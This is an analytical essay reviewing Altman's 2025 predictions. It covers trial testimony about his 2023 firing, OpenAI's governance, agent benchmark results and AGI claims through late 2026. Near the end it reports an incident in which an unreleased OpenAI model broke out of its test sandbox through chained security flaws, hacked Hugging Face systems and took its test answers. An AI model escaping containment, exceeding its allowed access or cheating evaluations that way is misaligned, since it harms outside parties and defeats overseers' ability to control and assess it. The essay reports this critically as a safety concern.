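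Sutskever testified in person on 11 May. He confirmed that he had called Altman a liar in the memo and said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", according to Reuters. He had changed his mind about the firing because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) reported that he called his vote to bring Altman back "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt. (Another report, Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, attached the phrase to the situation as a whole.)

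So Sutskever regretted what the firing did to the company, but he didn't withdraw his criticism of Altman. That criticism is more credible because his stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, gave him a strong financial reason not to damage the company's chief executive. The stake could also have influenced his change of heart in 2023, although he said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend.

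Sutskever's deposition also bears on whether the old board was "well-meaning". He recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever strongly disagreed in the circumstances. Her answer is defensible if the mission is to benefit humanity and the company is only a means, but it must have alarmed people whose jobs depended on the company. It suggests that she acted from conviction, which is roughly what Altman had said about the old board in his Bloomberg interview.

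### Altman's side and the verdict

Altman had revised his account before he testified. On 10 April 2026, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he published a blog post that included a list of regrets (Altman, 2026). He wrote that he was not proud of being "conflict-averse", or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", which had led to "a huge mess for the company". He also apologised to people he had hurt.

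The post is a clearer admission than "Reflections", in which Altman shared the blame for a failure of governance and expressed a general regret. In the post he said that his own conduct had been bad and had consequences, but he still didn't say what he had done. Aversion to conflict might explain why someone would tell two colleagues what each wanted to hear, which was Murati's complaint, but Altman did not make that connection himself or admit to misleading anyone.

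Altman testified on 12 May, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about "misunderstandings". He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said he had been angry and hurt to see years of work about to be destroyed. He said he could have had an easier life and made a lot of money at Microsoft, but returned because he cared about OpenAI's mission and its people. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports these remarks. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered "I do not think so", according to DW.

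"Misunderstandings" plausibly describes some of the incidents, such as Sutskever and Pachocki's conflicting impressions of how the company would be run. It is less convincing for the India release, where the complaint is that Altman said nothing. Murati's account of what he told her about the lawyers conflicts with his general denial. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the attack on Altman "character assassination", and Musk's side had an interest in making him look bad. But Murati, Toner and McCauley had no obvious stake in a Musk victory, and Toner had made much the same allegations two years earlier.

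Molo also played a clip from a 2024 podcast that helps explain the essay. In it, Altman said that although the board had the legal power to fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". The essay never made clear what the failure of governance was. In the clip, the failure is that the directors couldn't enforce their decision, which is close to what Altman's critics say. Under questioning from Savitt, Altman pointed out that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. That is formally correct, but most of the directors gave up their seats under the threat of a mass walkout.

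No court has ruled on the firing. On 18 May the nine jurors in Musk's trial found unanimously, after about two hours, that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Altman had lied to his board. Even a verdict on the merits would have concerned charitable trust and unjust enrichment, with the firing as background. The testimony is still useful because witnesses gave it under oath and faced hostile questions.

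### Whether OpenAI's governance became stronger

In January 2025 Altman praised OpenAI's new system of governance, presumably meaning the changes it had made the previous year. In March 2024 OpenAI had added Altman and three others to its board: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up a whistleblower hotline and created new board committees.

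At the time of the essay, OpenAI was proposing to end the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a recapitalisation, which reorganised its ownership, in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the for-profit company, and Microsoft's share is 27%. According to Piedmont Exedra, the deal also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and gave Microsoft rights to technology developed after AGI, which its early agreements with OpenAI had excluded. The nonprofit can control the company with a minority stake because it has the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

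Oversight is arguably stronger than it was in 2023. Sutskever blamed the rushed firing on inexperience, and the new directors had far more experience of running large organisations. Employees who distrust the chief executive now have a hotline, whereas in 2023 the directors relied on screenshots and disappearing emails. The nonprofit also kept the legal control it had been about to lose, and its share of OpenAI is worth about $220 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion.

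Musk's expert witness on nonprofits, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, argued that the nonprofit should have had more. He said it gave up significant value in Microsoft's 2023 investment and again in 2025 without properly assessing what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether there was any part of its mission the nonprofit couldn't afford to pursue. Schizer, whom Musk's side had paid at least $300,000, replied only that it could have had more money. Neither point has much bearing on whether the board can supervise Altman.

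The case that oversight is weaker has more to do with the directors' independence. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise, according to the New Yorker passages in Mowshowitz's newsletter. Tech Brew, summarising the same investigation, described the board as filled with Altman's allies. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried the directors who joined after the firing lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, wrote that the new directors were pressing harder for returns to investors and that there was little chance of another dramatic firing.

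OpenAI's board is probably more competent but less independent than it was in 2023. The old board had the legal power it needed, but it lost because employees were ready to leave with Altman and Microsoft was ready to hire them. None of the changes since has addressed that. A board that wanted to remove Altman today would likely prepare better, but it would also have to persuade directors who sit on the company's own board and investors whose returns are no longer capped. Still, the directors may not all be loyal to Altman. Some board members told the New Yorker that continuing doubts about the WilmerHale review could make another investigation necessary.

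## How the claims about agents, AGI and safety fared, 2025 to December 2026

### Agents in 2025

OpenAI released four agents in 2025. Operator, which used a web browser on the customer's behalf, came out in January. Deep research, which compiled long reports from online sources, followed in February, and Codex, a programming agent, in May. In July OpenAI combined the abilities of Operator and deep research in ChatGPT agent. In a June 2025 post, "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote as if his forecast had come true. He said the year had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", though the only work he named was writing code.

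The most thorough test of agents on paid work, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), came out in October. It used 240 projects, most of them past jobs bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design and video. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and three people compared its work with the freelancer's. A project counted as automated only if a majority thought that the agent's work met the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

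Hardly any of the agents' work passed. Manus, an agent from a start-up, had the highest pass rate, 2.5%, while GPT-5 managed 1.7% and ChatGPT agent 1.3%. ChatGPT agent completed projects worth $520 out of a possible total of about $144,000. The evaluators found almost half of the agents' work to be of poor quality and more than a third of it incomplete. Some agents delivered 8 seconds of video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

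The index gives no credit for a partly finished job that a person could complete, although many offices would use agents that way. It also excludes work that involves a team or talking to the client, and back-end programming, which the researchers' grading software couldn't handle. Leaving out the programming probably makes agents look worse than they were, and leaving out the team and client work makes them look better.

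Models did much better on OpenAI's own benchmark, GDPval. According to Mazeika and colleagues, they came close to human parity on certain tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. But doing one well-specified task is much easier than delivering a whole project. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They argued that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could take over a digital profession from end to end.

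At the end of 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport quoted Altman's forecast in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* and judged that it had failed. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He also cited Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought the industry's predictions had been too optimistic and preferred the phrase "the Decade of the Agent".

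Newport made an exception for programming, but he dated the success of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to "previous years". Both agents came out in 2025, though OpenAI had used the name Codex for an earlier model. So the best evidence for Altman's forecast comes from the year it covered. If he meant only that some agents would do work companies would otherwise pay people for, he was right, at least in software.

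The strong reading, that agents would measurably change what companies produce, looks wrong for 2025. Agents that fail more than 97% of freelance projects are unlikely to affect output much outside software, and Newport reported no such effect. OpenAI itself seems to have been unsure about demand at about the time Altman published his forecast. Altman told the podcast Invest Like the Best on 28 July 2026 that the company's biggest worry in early 2025 was whether revenue would justify the computing power it was buying, according to a Chinese translation by 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. OpenAI had branched out into consumer apps and media as a hedge. The worry seemed absurd to him in hindsight because the whole industry's revenue had grown so steeply. That growth shows that customers wanted AI, but not how much of the demand was for agents rather than chatbots.

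### Agents in 2026

Agents improved far more in 2026 than in the year Altman had picked. The change is clearest on the Remote Labor Index:

| Results published | Best agent | Best OpenAI model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, 2.5% | GPT-5, 1.7% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% | GPT-5.5, 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 20.8% |

The mid-2026 results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the improvement since October probably came from better working conditions. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its work until the work was satisfactory or spending reached the limit. That limit was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The median freelancer's fee was not much more than $150. Human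 judges remained essential. GPT-5.5 gave one client an attractive bathroom picture from an image generator instead of a render of its own crude 3D model. When the Center tried an automated judge, it put GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly three times the rate found by human judges.

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that the November figures come from Anthropic's own comparison. Hinchcliffe warns against reading 41.3% as a share of the world's jobs. The rise over about a year is still remarkable, and it is mostly due to a competitor of OpenAI.

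OpenAI's evidence is about its own researchers. In September it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, estimated how often agents succeed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

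An "intern" needs a lot of supervision if it can handle a task of several days but fails at most half-day tasks when left alone. The averages also hide wide differences, with agents succeeding at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing the code that serves models to customers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some researchers ran up bills of $23,000 a day for agents. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate on all of their work could be quite different.

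Even so, agents had joined OpenAI's workforce by then. Altman described a time when Codex stopped working and the company had to consider what would happen if its staff could no longer program without it (Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, 2026).

Epoch AI, which had less reason to flatter the models, ran a similar test on its own work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his job, and the AI failed every task. The group then assembled a larger set of its regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models scored 65% on average in October.

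A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, though, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system that is supposed to check its own work.

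Hong and colleagues observed in October that AI was beating people on more and more benchmarks, while its economic impact appeared to grow more slowly. They attributed the gap to benchmarks often including only tasks that are easy to grade, and to developers sometimes training their models specifically to do well on them.

In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt the software business very quickly and had been wrong about the speed, because "the economy just has so much inertia" (Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*). He blamed habit, saying that people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. In the fuller translation in Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), he admitted that he still clicked through his email and kept to-do lists when Codex could do much of this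 for him. He considered that mainly a failure of product design. He was also somewhat relieved, because he thought a slower transition would be smoother. Newport noted that Altman had said earlier in the year that he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a "jobs apocalypse".

Inertia explains some of this, and Altman deserves credit for using himself as the example, but it can't be the whole explanation. The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index had no old supplier or routine to stick with, and they still rejected most of what the agents produced. Epoch AI was trying to automate its work.

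### Whether OpenAI knew how to build AGI

"The Gentle Singularity" was bolder than "Reflections". Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He thought the least likely part of the work was over, because the scientific insights behind GPT-4 and o3 would take OpenAI very far. This is close to the middle reading of his January claim, that the ideas were mostly settled and OpenAI had engineering left to do. He also predicted that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" and that robots that could do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027.

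He then became less attached to the term AGI. In August 2025 he told CNBC that it was not a very useful one, as people defined it in different ways. His blog post of April 2026 described what OpenAI had achieved as having "figured out how to build very powerful AI", which avoids the question. (The post did mention AGI, but as an idea that "makes people do crazy things" when they want to be the one to control it.)

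By July 2026 Altman was using the term again and said that AGI was very near. According to 龙's translation, he found it hard to name things that GPT-5.6 couldn't do, but he said it could not learn continuously as it worked or carry out complex physical tasks independently. He conceded that the standard for AGI had shifted, and thought that OpenAI's staff in 2019 would have called the current models AGI.

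If OpenAI had a complete method for building AGI in January 2025, it would presumably have included a way for models to keep learning, which was still missing eighteen months later. OpenAI may have known what to do and needed time to do it, but it seems more likely that Altman was confident in a research direction that turned out to be very good.

By early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not declared that it had reached AGI. It also had less to gain from doing so than when Altman wrote the essay. A declaration would no longer cut off Microsoft's access to new technology, because the October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights until 2032, whether or not OpenAI reached AGI first. Under that agreement, OpenAI's board could no longer settle the matter by its own vote, but verification by the independent panel would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft.

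The best evidence that AGI was near came from science and mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, reports that the company's new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. They also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. This took 30 hours and, according to Hinchcliffe, roughly 1,000 agents.

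The physics results fulfil Altman's prediction about novel insights. They are also evidence for level four on OpenAI's internal scale, AI that helps to make inventions. The work on Fermat's Last Theorem is weaker evidence for these claims, because mathematicians had already proved the theorem. It is better evidence that large teams of agents can finish a long and exacting job.

These results are much weaker evidence about whether AI meets the Charter's definition, which covers most economically valuable work. Very little of that work resembles theoretical physics, and few jobs produce results that a computer can check, as formal mathematics does. Epoch AI's test is better evidence because its tasks are ordinary office work. The models fell short of employees on all of them. The Remote Labor Index is also evidence that the Charter's standard has not been met. Neither test includes physical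 work, where Altman admitted a gap.

By one of Altman's looser definitions, AI that handles complex problems "at human level, in many fields" (*Three Observations*), AGI arguably existed by late 2026. It is less clear whether AI had met another, a remote employee who is a great software engineer. OpenAI's agents wrote a lot of the company's code but failed at three-quarters of its serving code. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed an Anthropic model in software engineering. Ethan Mollick, who had doubted in January 2025 that organisations would change as fast as the technology, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). "Jagged" seems accurate for a system that can solve open problems in physics but can't reliably pick out the main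 finding of a research project.

OpenAI was still far from meeting the reported financial definition of AGI, $100 billion in profits. Windows Central put the company's 2026 revenue at roughly $25 billion and its planned spending on computing power alone at $50 billion.

### Gradual release as a route to safety

Altman still defended iterative deployment in August 2026. He told Senra he mainly feared that AI would become too capable for people to control, and that efforts to prevent this would concentrate power in too few hands. According to Huxiu's summary of his position, companies should make AI safer by releasing it, reporting incidents and correcting faults, because they cannot test its effects on society in a laboratory. He thought the experience of ChatGPT's billion users had proved the approach right.

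OpenAI released increasingly capable models to a very large number of people and could correct many faults as they appeared. That experience is real evidence about the models it released, but Mowshowitz's objection in January 2025 was about far more capable ones, whose faults might not resemble those of earlier systems.

An incident Altman described in July makes that objection more pressing. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model combined several previously unknown security flaws to break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. It reached the internet, broke into systems at Hugging Face (a platform where developers share AI models) and took the answers to its test. Altman said no other safety incident had affected him so strongly. OpenAI paused the training involved and began to reconsider how it secures its sandboxes.

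Iterative deployment could not have prevented this, because it works only if a model is harmless until the company releases it. Here a model that no customer had ever used broke into an outside company. In the same interview Altman said that AI developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, provided this did not look like collusion between the leading laboratories. In January 2025 he had said that the only appropriate way to address the risks was to "ship product and learn". By September 2026 he was saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

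Release doesn't guarantee that society learns in time, either. In October 2026 security researchers using AI found critical flaws, some 20 years old, in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Altman told Cheeky Pint that models had been getting good at this for a while, but "people just hadn't really used them to go look at everything out there". The result is mixed for his position, because people with access to the models did find the flaws, but much later than they could have. He also said his field had not done "a great job" of explaining why the technology's possible harms were worth it, which was a common complaint about "Reflections".

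Anthropic has tried a more cautious kind of gradual release by offering two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. This lets a company learn from real use without giving everyone the most dangerous abilities at once.

Keeping a dangerous model entirely in-house may well be the responsible choice, but it fits badly with the essay's argument. The public can adapt only to systems it has seen, and the larger the gap between released and unreleased models, the less it learns about what is coming. Withholding a model also doesn't remove the danger, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. In October, in his conversation with Cheeky Pint, Altman still described sandboxing superhuman models as an unsolved problem.
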